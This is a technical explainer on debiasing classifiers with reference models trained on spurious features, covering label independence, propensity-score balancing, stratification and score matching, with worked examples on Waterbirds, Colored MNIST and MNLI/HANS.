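# Reference models trained on spurious features, and what label independence guarantees when debiasing classifiers

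## What does it mean for a classifier to ignore a spurious feature?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers now learn their decision rule from labelled examples, and the rule they learn is not always the one their designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term shortcut learning for cases where the rule does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In one of its examples, a network recognises cows on grass but fails on cows elsewhere, because grass was enough to pick out the cows in training. Debiasing methods try to train a classifier that does not rely on the shortcut. One family of these methods first deliberately trains a second classifier to use the shortcut, then uses its output to rearrange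 the training data.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, constructed an example of shortcut learning by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task was to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A standard image network, trained in the ordinary way, reached 97.3% test accuracy when each combination of bird and background was weighted by its share of the training set. On the worst of the four combinations it reached 60.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The network had classified every training picture correctly, including the rare combinations, so the problem could not be seen in its training accuracy.

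Training data often isn't enough to determine which rule is right. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons appeared at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller than the stars. A classifier can separate these pictures by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, and all three rules work equally well on a test set built the same way. Their small network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer predicted shape.

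Shape counts as the right feature only because people would have wanted the classifier to use it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same point about the bird pictures. For someone sorting them by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is the spurious one.

### Features, labels and ordinary training

X is the input, here the whole picture, and Y is the label, waterbird or landbird. The core features C are the parts of the input that determine the class, here the bird's bill, feet and plumage. The spurious features S are the parts whose relation to the label holds in the training data but can change elsewhere, here the background. The target model f is the classifier people mean to use, and f(X) is its output.

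Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Some researchers use the term for a feature that fails when the data distribution shifts, others for a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and others for a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can break. Defining S by a relation that can change fits the first usage.

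Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Among the classifiers that a network can represent, it looks for one that makes the average loss on the n training examples as small as possible:

f_ERM = argmin over f of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the loss ℓ measures how far the output lies from the label. The trouble lies partly in the average. The bird dataset has 4,795 training pictures, and only 56 of them show a waterbird on land. A classifier that got all 56 wrong and everything else right would still have a training accuracy of 98.8%. Ease of learning matters too. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, ERM tends to pick up the spurious feature when it is easier to learn than the core features, or when the core features are the noisier of the two.

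### Independence in a table of counts

Two variables are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. Y ⟂ S means that P(Y = y | S = s) = P(Y = y) for all values y and s. Conditional independence requires the same within each group, so f(X) ⟂ S | Y means that among examples with the same label, learning the background does not change the probabilities of the output.

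Take an invented set of 4,000 pictures with the same 95-to-5 pattern, and an imaginary f that is right nine times in ten.

| Bird (Y) | Background (S) | Pictures | Output "waterbird" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird | water | 950 | 855 | 90% |
| waterbird | land | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| landbird | water | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| landbird | land | 2,850 | 285 | 10% |

The label and background depend on each other. Waterbirds appear in a quarter of all the pictures, but in 86% of the 1,100 with water backgrounds and under 2% of the 2,900 with land backgrounds.

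f outputs "waterbird" for 90% of waterbird pictures and 10% of landbird pictures, whatever the background, so f(X) ⟂ S | Y holds. But f(X) ⟂ S does not hold, because f outputs "waterbird" for 79% of the water pictures (870 of 1,100) and 11% of the land pictures (330 of 2,900). The output depends on the background only because it follows the bird, and the bird is correlated with the background. This is not a fault in f, since a perfect classifier would show an even wider gap, 86% against less than 2%.

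### Four conditions under one word

Someone who claims that f ignores S may have any of these in mind:

1. The accuracy of f stays the same when the relation of S to Y changes.
2. The output of f is independent of S: f(X) ⟂ S.
3. The output of f is independent of S given the label: f(X) ⟂ S | Y.
4. The output for each single example would have been the same had its S been different.

The condition on accuracy is the practical one, but it must specify which changes count. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) let the non-causal link between S and Y vary and hold the causal relationships fixed. They also hold fixed the overall share of each class, because changing it can affect a classifier's performance even when S and Y are not associated. The imaginary f meets the condition. If most of the waterbirds were moved onto land and most of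 the landbirds onto water, f would still be right nine times in ten, because that is its accuracy in every row of the table.

The two independence conditions have a longer history in fairness research, where S is a protected attribute such as sex or race. There, f(X) ⟂ S is called demographic parity and f(X) ⟂ S | Y is called equalized odds. The imaginary f satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, and a classifier that makes no errors on those 4,000 pictures cannot satisfy demographic parity on them. A target model is spurious-free if it satisfies f(X) ⟂ S | Y.

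The condition on single examples is counterfactual invariance, which Veitch and colleagues write as f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′, where X(s) is the input as it would have been with S set to s. For the birds, this means that pasting the same gull onto a forest must not change the output. They also point out that the two independence conditions are generally incompatible with each other, and that even satisfying the one that suits the data does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. A proof that a method satisfies one of the four conditions therefore does not by itself prove that it satisfies another.

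### The test beds

Colored MNIST is the most artificial of the datasets researchers use to test debiasing methods. Arjovsky and colleagues built it for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) from MNIST, a set of grey images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and then coloured each image red or green so that colour matched the final label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. Colour (S) therefore predicts the label better than the shape of the digit (C) does in training, but indicates the wrong label for 90% of test images. A network they trained by ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, while the best possible classifier that ignores colour would score 75% on both. Li and colleagues tracked training on a two-class version and observed that the network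 learned colour quickly and that the digit became dominant only later.

Waterbirds is a bird dataset created by Sagawa and colleagues. In the test set, they placed each kind of bird on land and on water in equal numbers, so that accuracy on the rare combinations is measured on more than a handful of pictures. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

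The language test bed has two datasets, one for training and one for testing. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a set of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of English. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

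HANS tests models trained on MNLI. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that such models output "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, as with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". By their count, the MNLI training set has 2,158 cases that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, so a model could classify them correctly by using a second shortcut based on negation. HANS has 10,000 generated pairs for this rule and 10,000 for each of two narrower rules, which predict entailment when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete phrase within it. The rules give the wrong answer on half of the pairs. On that half, the four models that McCoy and colleagues tested mostly scored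 below 10%, where chance is 50%. The spurious feature S here is word overlap, which can't be removed from a sentence pair the way a background can be cut out of a picture, because the same words carry the meaning.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, strictly define a spurious feature as one that carries information about Y that C lacks during training, but carries no such information once the model is in use. Neither Waterbirds nor Colored MNIST quite fits this definition. In Waterbirds the species determines the label, so the background adds no information when the bird is clearly visible, even in training. In Colored MNIST the colour adds information in training, but it remains informative in the test set, where its relation to the label is reversed. The looser definition of S, as a feature whose relation to Y can change, covers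 both datasets but hides a difference that matters for debiasing. A classifier that ignores colour must lose training accuracy on Colored MNIST, whereas one that ignores the background on Waterbirds need not lose any, at least in principle.

### The idea under examination

These debiasing methods start with a reference model r, a classifier that predicts Y from S alone. They then group training examples with similar outputs of r, or weight the examples, so that the output of r carries no information about Y, a condition called label independence. Finally, they train f on the grouped or weighted data. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) study a similar method, which uses a reference model to divide the training data into two groups. Their ideal reference model relies on S alone, and their ideal division puts the examples where S agrees with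 Y in one group and the rest in the other. They show that a representation of the input that ignores S, by which they mean one independent of S, then meets the constraint used to train the final model. This result is limited, because other representations might meet the constraint too.

Label independence relates the output of r to the label, whereas the goal is a relation between the output of f and S. The reasoning behind label independence is that ERM uses S because S helps to predict Y, so if S no longer helps, ERM should no longer use it. This leaves open whether f must ignore S when r has trained on S alone and its output carries no information about Y anywhere in the data on which f trains.

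## How is a model trained to see only the spurious features?

The ideal reference model outputs P(Y | S), the probability of each label given only the spurious features. For the invented set of 4,000 bird pictures, an ideal r gives "waterbird" a probability of 86% for every picture with water and 1.7% for every picture with land, whatever the bird. Puli, Joshi and colleagues compared several debiasing methods in *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) and concluded that all of them rely on an approximation to this model. The methods differ in what their users must know to build that approximation.

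A real r can use core features, so that its output also depends on the bird. It can also miss part of S, for instance by recognising lakes but not the open sea. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020) turn these failures into two conditions on the set of networks from which r comes. The recall condition requires that some network in the set come close to predicting S, whatever the data. The precision condition, r(X) ⟂ C | S, requires that among pictures with the same background, the output of r carry no information about the bird. They offer both as conceptual tools and do not expect real networks to satisfy them exactly.

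Researchers build r in four main ways, which require progressively less knowledge of S.

### Hand-made features

Someone who can list the spurious features can compute them for each example and train a small classifier on the results. For MNLI, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, gave a linear classifier five features of each sentence pair:

1. whether the hypothesis is a sub-sequence of the premise;
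2. whether all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise;
3. the percentage of the hypothesis's words that appear there;
4. the average distance from a word in one sentence to the closest word in the other, using word vectors that place words of similar meaning near each other;
5. the largest of these distances.

For McCoy and colleagues' pair of sentences about the doctor and the actor, the first three features have values typical of entailment, and none of the listed features shows who paid whom. Clark and colleagues also forced r to give equal probability to "neutral" and "contradiction", so that it would only separate entailment from the rest. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) used a similar list in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* and added whether the hypothesis is a subtree of the premise's parse tree, which corresponds to the HANS rule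 about complete phrases. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) still used linear classifiers on word-overlap features in *A Win-win Deal*, training them for both MNLI and a paraphrase task.

A hand-made list misses whatever its maker did not think of. An experiment by Clark and colleagues on question answering suggests how much this can matter. Each test passage contained an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One reference scored each sentence of a passage by the words it shared with the question. A second did the same but ignored pronouns and numbers, which the added sentences never shared with the question. With the same method of training f, the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) rose from 42.5 without debiasing to 44.4 with the first reference and 47.2 with the second. The second reference was tailored using knowledge of how the test set was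 made, which someone facing an unknown shift would not have.

The inputs to r can also contain core features. A hypothesis that shares no words with its premise is less likely to follow from it, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that such features are essential to the task. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also included similarities computed from the internal representations of BERT, a pretrained language model, which may capture more of the meaning than a count of shared words does. In addition, r usually trains on the same examples as f. If r is flexible enough to memorise them, its output reproduces the label instead of P(Y | S), though a linear classifier with five inputs can memorise very little.

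### Partial inputs

When the spurious features are hard to list but their location in the input is known, the builder can train r on that part alone. In MNLI, this means giving r the hypothesis without its premise. Whether one sentence follows from another should depend on both, so a hypothesis-only model that beats chance has probably learned habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give the example of "nobody", "no" and "not", which often appear in hypotheses labeled "contradiction".

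The same approach works for images. If the task is to detect an enlarged heart in a chest X-ray, one could mask the heart and lungs and train r on the remaining patches, which might still differ between hospitals or machines. Puli and colleagues treat such masking as one kind of semantic corruption, a transformation T of the input that satisfies T(X) ⟂ C | S. This is the precision condition applied to the input of r instead of its output. Replacing every pixel with noise would also satisfy it but would destroy S, so a useful corruption must preserve the spurious features.

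Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments show that a reference trained on only part of the input can miss spurious features. They trained BERT on MNLI with different references and tested it on HANS and on a "hard" subset of MNLI, made up of pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. In the version below, training multiplies the outputs of r and f.

| Reference used in training | Hard MNLI | HANS |
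|---|---|---|
| none | 77.6% | 61.9% |
| hypothesis only | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| overlap features | 77.9% | 66.3% |
| both references | 78.6% | 68.0% |

The hypothesis-only reference helped on the hard pairs but not on HANS, because measuring word overlap requires both sentences. The reference trained on overlap features helped on HANS but hardly at all on the hard pairs. Debiasing against one spurious feature did little to protect against the other, and the builders had to know about both.

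Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also believe that a hypothesis can contain information the task needs, so removing everything a hypothesis-only model uses may hurt the target. They point to an earlier method that removed such features from the network's representation of the sentence. That method's accuracy was 66.3% on the hard subset of SNLI, another inference dataset, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training.

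### Restricted networks

Texture is hard to list and has no fixed place in a picture. Bahng and colleagues' solution is to give r the whole input but choose a network that can't represent the core features. For images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, they used a network that processes each pixel separately, which can register colours but not shapes. For photographs they used BagNet18, whose output combines evidence from patches at most 43 pixels wide, where the ordinary network they compared it with, ResNet18, can combine evidence across 435 pixels. For videos of human actions, they used a network that processes frames one at a time and so has no access to movement. (Their debiasing method, ReBias, trains f to be statistically independent of such networks.)

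This approach requires no description of individual textures, but the builder must still know that S is local and C is not. Waterbirds does not fit that assumption well, because a patch 43 pixels wide can show plumage, a core feature, as well as water. Some of Puli and colleagues' corruptions have a similar weakness, since they scramble the order of image patches or short runs of words but leave each piece intact.

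### An ordinary model as the reference

The last construction needs no description of S, because the builder trains a model by ERM and assumes that it has learned the shortcut. Just Train Twice (2021) then gives extra weight to the examples that this model misclassifies. Learning from Failure (2020) trains r with a loss that favours examples r already classifies confidently, assuming that the shortcut works on those examples. Three methods in *EMO-Debias* (2025), a benchmark of debiasing methods for speech emotion recognition, still train r with that loss.

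An ERM model is a good reference only if it ignores C, and Puli and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to confirm this. Whether it ignores C depends largely on when training stops. The standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds eventually classified every training picture correctly, so Just Train Twice would have found no mistakes to give extra weight. In practice, its users choose the number of training passes using examples annotated with S, so the method still relies on knowledge of the spurious feature.

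*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) calls training such references robustly an open problem. It observes that the rare examples in which S disagrees with Y act like mislabelled ones when r is learning the shortcut, so it trains r on synthetic images in which the two always agree. But the conflicting examples were the only evidence that distinguishes S from C. If every waterbird is on water, r can predict the label equally well from the bird or the background, and the only reason for it to learn the background is that it is easier.

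*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) chooses the input of r automatically. It finds the words that contribute most to a trained language model's output and trains r to predict the label from those words alone. The paper concedes that these words may be genuine features rather than spurious ones. In "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", the word "excellent" contributes most because it expresses the opinion. *DBR* therefore masks the chosen words only some of the time, and more often when r is confident. But a reference trained on "excellent" would be confident because the word does indicate the label, so this may not protect such words from masking. The method still raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6%.

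When r uses C, a debiasing method can remove the feature it is supposed to preserve. Colored MNIST provides a simple example. Across its two training sets, colour agrees with the label for 85% of images and shape for 75%, and the two are independent given the label. The table shows 10,000 such images before and after weighting each one by 1 divided by the probability that r gives to its true label. One reference uses only colour, and the other uses both colour and shape, as an ERM model might.

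| What agrees with the label | Images | Weighted, r uses colour | Weighted, r uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour and shape | 6,375 | 7,500 | 6,750 |
| colour only | 2,125 | 2,500 | 3,250 |
| shape only | 1,125 | 7,500 | 3,250 |
| neither | 375 | 2,500 | 6,750 |
| *share where colour agrees* | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| *share where shape agrees* | 75% | 75% | 50% |

Weighting the data with either reference makes colour useless for predicting the label. Shape keeps all of its predictive value with the colour-only reference, but the mixed reference makes shape useless too, so no target trained on the weighted data can do better than guessing. Label independence holds in both cases, so checking it cannot show whether r uses the core feature as well as the spurious one.

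*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) created a more extreme case by swapping the features' roles. In its dataset, MCOLOR, colour determines the label apart from some noise, and the digit's shape is the spurious feature. The paper tested Learning from Failure and EIIL, the method of Creager and colleagues that divides the data using an ERM reference model. For comparison, it also tested ordinary ERM and invariant risk minimization (IRM), which receives the true division of the data into two training sets.

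| Method | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM, given the true division | 66.4% | 84.7% |

On Colored MNIST, the ERM reference relied on colour, which was spurious, so suppressing it was right. On MCOLOR, colour was still the better predictor, but it was the core feature. EIIL therefore suppressed colour and relied on shape, which agreed with the label for only 10% of the test images, and it did far worse than ordinary training would have.

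### Why some outside knowledge is unavoidable

No analysis of the pooled images and labels could have let EIIL distinguish Colored MNIST from MCOLOR. In Colored MNIST, colour's agreement with the label differs between the two training sets and shape's does not. In MCOLOR, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both training sets, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the two training sets are pooled in equal parts, without recording which image came from which, colour agrees 85% of the time and shape 75% in both datasets. Every combination of colour, shape and label then has the same probability in Colored MNIST as in MCOLOR. An algorithm that receives only images and labels must therefore treat the two datasets alike, and what it learns will fail on at least one of them. IRM succeeds on both because it also receives the training set each image came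 from, so it can detect which relation changed.

Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When data are pooled from several environments (sources or conditions that differ in how S relates to Y), another process with different core and spurious features could always have generated the same distribution of inputs and labels. Puli and colleagues prove a related result about accuracy. For any learning algorithm, there is a family of distributions, differing only in how S relates to Y, for which a suitable predictor would be 90% accurate on every member, but the algorithm, trained on data from one member, does no better than chance on some other member. Their proof, like the colour example, uses two families that require incompatible predictors but share one distribution of inputs and labels, from which the training data might come.

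Under these theorems, a method can still succeed on a particular dataset, but its success depends on an assumption from outside the data, and each way of constructing r makes one. Using a list of features assumes that the list is right, using a partial input assumes that the withheld part contains C, and using a restricted network assumes that C is too complex for it. Using an ERM reference assumes that the easiest or strongest predictor is the spurious one, which is true of Colored MNIST and false of MCOLOR. Lin and colleagues suggest working out how the environments differ from extra information that often comes with data, such as the time of a measurement or the location of a satellite image. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) also treats knowledge of the spurious correlation as necessary, and its guarantee for the target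 assumes an ideal reference.

### Checking a reference

The most direct way to check whether r uses only S is to test it on data in which S and Y are independent. If it does, its accuracy there should be no better than chance. It should also do well on data like the training set, since a model that guesses at random would pass the first test. Bahng and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel network passed both tests, with 100% accuracy on digits coloured as in training and 10.0% on digits coloured at random, where chance is 10%.

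BagNet18 did not pass, because its accuracy stayed far above the roughly 11% expected by chance. It scored 67.7% on ordinary test images from nine classes. To approximate independence, Bahng and colleagues clustered the images by texture and averaged the accuracy over combinations of texture and class, and BagNet18 still scored 65.9%. The small patches it sees may contain parts of objects, or the clusters may have been too coarse to balance the textures. The video network fell from 50.7% on ordinary clips to 18.4% on clips of a mime artist performing the same ten actions without props or setting, which is much closer to the 10% expected by chance.

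If some examples are annotated for S, one can also compare r's outputs among examples with the same value of S. An ideal r gives waterbirds on water the same average probability of "waterbird" as landbirds on water. A gap means that r is using information about the bird. This check can detect such a leak without a balanced test set, but it requires a few annotated examples of each combination of bird and background.

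Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Vision Transformer via Debiased Self-Attention*, try to enforce purity during training. Unlike the usual reference model, theirs predicts S (a person's gender, say) instead of Y (hair colour). They use annotations for both to train it to predict gender well and hair colour badly. But poor performance on Y is weak evidence of purity, because the network's internal features may still contain information about Y even when the part that outputs Y fails. If gender and hair colour are correlated, features that reveal one must partly reveal the other.

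A probe, a new classifier trained on a network's internal features, is a better test of what those features contain. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) attaches one to a trained target to estimate how much information about S the target could use. A probe trained to predict C among examples with equal S could audit a reference in the same way, but if it fails, it may be too weak to detect information about C that the features do contain.

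Spurious features can be hard to separate from useful ones without annotations. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks a network's internal features into components and identifies those that seem to carry the bias. On coloured digits, the identified components had an average correlation with colour of 0.40 to 0.48, higher than the 0.14 to 0.26 for other pairings but far from 1. Suppressing them did not reliably help and sometimes reduced worst-group accuracy, because removing the colour direction also removed information about the digit's shape.

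How pure r needs to be depends on how rare the exceptions to the shortcut are. Puli and colleagues consider an r trained on corrupted inputs and compare the training data reweighted by its output, P_r, with the data that an ideal reference would produce, P_ideal. They prove that

‖P_ideal − P_r‖₁ ≤ m · ε

where ε is the root-mean-square difference between the output of r and P(Y | S), and m is at least the root mean square of 1 divided by the probability that r gives to the true label, both averaged over the ideal data. For the 4,000 bird pictures, m is about 25 even when r is nearly ideal, mostly because of the waterbirds on land, whose true label has a probability of only 1.7%. The distance on the left can never exceed 2, so the bound says nothing unless ε is below about 0.08. An upper bound does not prove that larger errors do harm, but the rare pictures are clearly sensitive to small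 ones. If r gave the land pictures a 3.4% probability of "waterbird" instead of 1.7%, an error of less than two percentage points, the 50 waterbirds on land would receive half the weight they should.

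## How is the data arranged so that the reference says nothing about the label?

Suppose r is ideal and outputs P(Y | S). One way to stop S from predicting Y is to group the training examples by S and balance the labels within each group. This is easy when S is one of two backgrounds, but not when S is a richer feature. For bird photographs, *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes S to be the 11,760-pixel border around a central square. Almost no two photographs have the same border, so each group would contain one photograph and there would be nothing to balance. Grouping by the output of r avoids this problem because r reduces the whole border to one number, though it is less obvious that one number is enough.

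### The balancing-score theorem

The proof comes from the statistics of medical studies. Without random assignment, patients who receive a treatment differ from those who don't in age, weight and many other measurements, and few pairs of patients agree on all of them. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, proved that it is enough to compare patients with the same probability of treatment given their measurements, which they called the propensity score. With Y in the place of the treatment and S in the place of the measurements, this score is what an ideal r outputs:

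e(S) = P(Y = 1 | S)

**Theorem.** Y ⟂ S | e(S). Among examples with the same score, the label and the spurious features are independent.

**Proof.** Take the examples whose score is c, and let s be any value of S among them.

- P(Y = 1 | S = s, e(S) = c) = P(Y = 1 | S = s) = c, because s already determines the score.
- P(Y = 1 | e(S) = c) is an average of P(Y = 1 | S = s) over all values s with score c. Every term is c, so the average is c.

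The two probabilities are equal, so learning s does not change the probability of the label. ∎

The proof requires no assumption about how S is distributed or whether S influences Y. The theorem therefore holds both for a medical study, where the measurements come before the treatment, and for Waterbirds, whose makers started with the bird and chose a background to go with it.

Rosenbaum and Rubin also identified every other function of S with this property. They call b(S) a balancing score if Y ⟂ S | b(S), and they prove that b(S) is one exactly when e(S) can be computed from it. If b had the same value for two backgrounds with different shares of waterbirds, the background would still help predict the bird among images with that value. Grouping by b(S) can therefore be finer than grouping by e(S), but never coarser. So r only needs to give different outputs to values of S with different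 scores e(S), and those outputs don't have to be the right probabilities.

*Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Saxon and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to more than two classes, where the score becomes the full list of probabilities P(Y = y | S). For MNLI, this means grouping sentence pairs by r's probabilities for all three labels, because two pairs with the same probability of "entailment" can have different probabilities of "contradiction".

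### Ten thousand images with two cues

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, half with label 1. Each image has two spurious cues, a colour and a small patch in one corner. Each cue matches the label in 80% of the images, and the cues are independent of each other given the label.

| Cues | Images, label 1 | Images, label 0 | Ideal r | Weight, label 1 | Weight, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both indicate 1 | 3,200 | 200 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 8.5 |
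| colour 1, patch 0 | 800 | 800 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| colour 0, patch 1 | 800 | 800 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| both indicate 0 | 200 | 3,200 | 0.06 | 8.5 | 0.53 |

The output of r takes one of three values, so it divides the images into three groups, or strata. The middle stratum contains two patterns of S. Within it, each pattern is equally common under both labels, as the theorem requires, so knowing which pattern an image has does not help predict its label. Merging patterns makes the method practical, because ten independent cues of equal strength would produce 1,024 patterns but only 11 scores.

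Within each stratum the label is now independent of both cues. In the data as a whole it is not, because label 1 makes up 94% of one stratum and 6% of another. A classifier trained on all the images together could still use the cues to work out the stratum, and from that the likely label. The weights in the table prevent this. In stratum g, an example with label y receives the weight

w = P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | g)

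In the top row, each image with label 1 gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.94 = 0.53, and each image with label 0 gets 0.5 / 0.06 = 8.5, using unrounded shares. The 3,200 images with label 1 have a total weight of 3,200 × 0.53 = 1,700, and the 200 images with label 0 have a total weight of 200 × 8.5 = 1,700. The two weights are swapped in the bottom row, and the middle stratum needs no correction. Both labels have the same total weight for every pattern of cues, so neither cue predicts the label.

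Puli and colleagues derive the formula for the case where S itself is available. Any joint distribution can be written as P(x, y, s) = P(s) P(y | s) P(x | y, s). Multiplying by the weight gives

P(s) P(y | s) P(x | y, s) × P(y) / P(y | s) = P(s) P(y) P(x | y, s)

Weighting removes the factor that linked Y to S and leaves the rest of the distribution unchanged. Each label and each pattern of cues keeps its overall share, and images with a given label and cues look the same as before, because P(x | y, s) has not changed. With an ideal r, weighting by stratum gives the same result, since P(y | g) equals P(y | s) for every s in the stratum.

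Every stratum must contain both labels, because weighting cannot create missing images. If the dataset lacked the 200 images with label 0 in the top row, the label would be constant in that stratum and so trivially independent of S, but a classifier could still infer label 1 whenever both cues indicated it. Even when the 200 images are present, any peculiarity they happen to share counts 8.5 times as much after weighting, and a trained network may not respond to such large weights in the way the arithmetic suggests.

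### Cutting continuous outputs into strata

A real r gives almost every example a slightly different output, so there has to be a rule for where one stratum ends and the next begins. The statistical-split algorithm of Chen and colleagues adapts a procedure for propensity scores from a textbook by Imbens and Rubin. For two classes it works as follows:

1. Put all the training examples in one group.
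2. Convert each output of r in the group to log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)).
3. Compare the mean log-odds of the examples with label 1 and label 0, using a two-sample t-test. The t-statistic is the difference between the means divided by its standard error.
4. If t exceeds a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set at 10, split the group at the median output of r and go back to step 2 with each half.
5. Otherwise, keep the group as a stratum.

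For more than two classes, they suggest replacing the t-test with one-way analysis of variance or the Kruskal–Wallis test.

On the 10,000 images, the mean log-odds are 1.66 for label 1 and −1.66 for label 0, and t is about 106. The median output is 0.5, so the first split separates the 3,400 images with an output of 0.06 from the rest. These images all have the same output, so there is no difference to test and they become a stratum. Among the other 6,600 images, t is about 46 and the median is 0.94. The second split separates the 3,200 images at 0.5 from the 3,400 at 0.94, and the algorithm stops with the same three strata as in the table.

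An implementation needs a rule for ties. If more than half of a group shares the lowest output, nothing lies below the median and the split leaves the group undivided.

A t-test compares only means, and two labels can have the same mean log-odds even when their outputs are distributed differently. This can't happen with an ideal r, because label 1 is more common among examples with higher outputs, so its mean must be higher unless every output in the stratum is the same. If they are all the same, the theorem applies and S is independent of Y in that stratum. Exact label independence within a stratum therefore establishes what the method needs when r is ideal, but this isn't guaranteed when r is badly calibrated.

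In practice the independence is only approximate. A t-statistic threshold of 10 is lenient, since researchers often treat a value of about 2 as significant. The difference in means it allows also depends on group size. With balanced labels, a group of 50,000 examples reaches t = 10 when the two means differ by 0.09 standard deviations. A group of 400 reaches it only when they differ by a full standard deviation, so small groups can retain a strong dependence.

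A lower threshold produces more strata, but the extra strata do not always correspond to different cues. Chen and colleagues tested several thresholds on 50,000 digit images in which colour matches the label 90% of the time and a corner patch matches it 70% of the time. An ideal r would have four different outputs on these images. They used a network trained by ERM as r, and the algorithm produced 6 strata with a threshold of 20, 9 with a threshold of 10 and 15 with a threshold of 5. A rule that split a stratum whenever the p-value was below 0.01 produced 23. The extra strata show that the network's output varied among images with the same cues, possibly because it also responded to the digit.

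*The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1981), an earlier version of the same work, gives a bound on the dependence that an approximate score can leave. If the score used for grouping is always within ε of e(S), then within a group P(Y = 1 | S) differs from the group's average by less than 2ε, because both are within ε of the group's shared score.

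This bound is less reassuring when one label is rare in a stratum, because weighting magnifies small errors there, as it did for the waterbirds on land. In a dataset where half of all pictures show waterbirds, a stratum might combine two land backgrounds in equal numbers, with waterbirds in 1% of the pictures with the first background and 3% of those with the second. A score of 2% is within one percentage point of the true rate for both, but after weighting, waterbirds make up 33% of the pictures with the first background and 60% of those with the second.

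### Matching on the score

Matching balances the data by choosing examples instead of weighting them. Wang and colleagues draw a training example, then look for examples of other classes with the same score, or the closest available. They put the example and its matches into the mini-batch, the small set of examples the network trains on at each step. Their score comes from a generative model instead of a reference classifier. They fit this model, which infers S, to training data from several environments and use it to calculate P(Y | S).

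Matching and weighting are equivalent on the 10,000 images. Suppose each image gets a random partner with the other label and the same score, and partners can be reused. In the top stratum, each of the 200 images with label 0 then appears 17 times on average, once as the original image and 16 times as a partner, and each of the 3,200 images with label 1 appears 1.06 times. These counts are exactly twice the weights of 8.5 and 0.53. If each image could appear only once, 3,000 images in each outer stratum would have no partner, and only 4,000 of the 10,000 would remain.

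With m classes, full balance requires a partner from each of the other m − 1. If each example gets only a partners, drawn from a randomly chosen classes, Wang and colleagues show that exact matches produce batches in which the probability of label y given S is

(1 / (a + 1)) × [a / (m − 1) + ((m − 1 − a) / (m − 1)) × P(Y = y | S)]

With ten classes and three partners, a 90% probability of a label given the colour falls to 23%, still well above the 10% in a balanced batch. Adding partners reduces this dependence further, but the added partners tend to be worse matches. On a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, test accuracy first rose with the number of partners, then levelled off and declined slightly.

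On that dataset, matching raised ERM's accuracy from 14.3% to 69.8%, where 75% is the best possible without using colour. On the usual two-class version, accuracy rose only from 10.0% to 37.6%. According to the theory of Wang and colleagues, more classes make S easier to infer, which may explain part of the difference.

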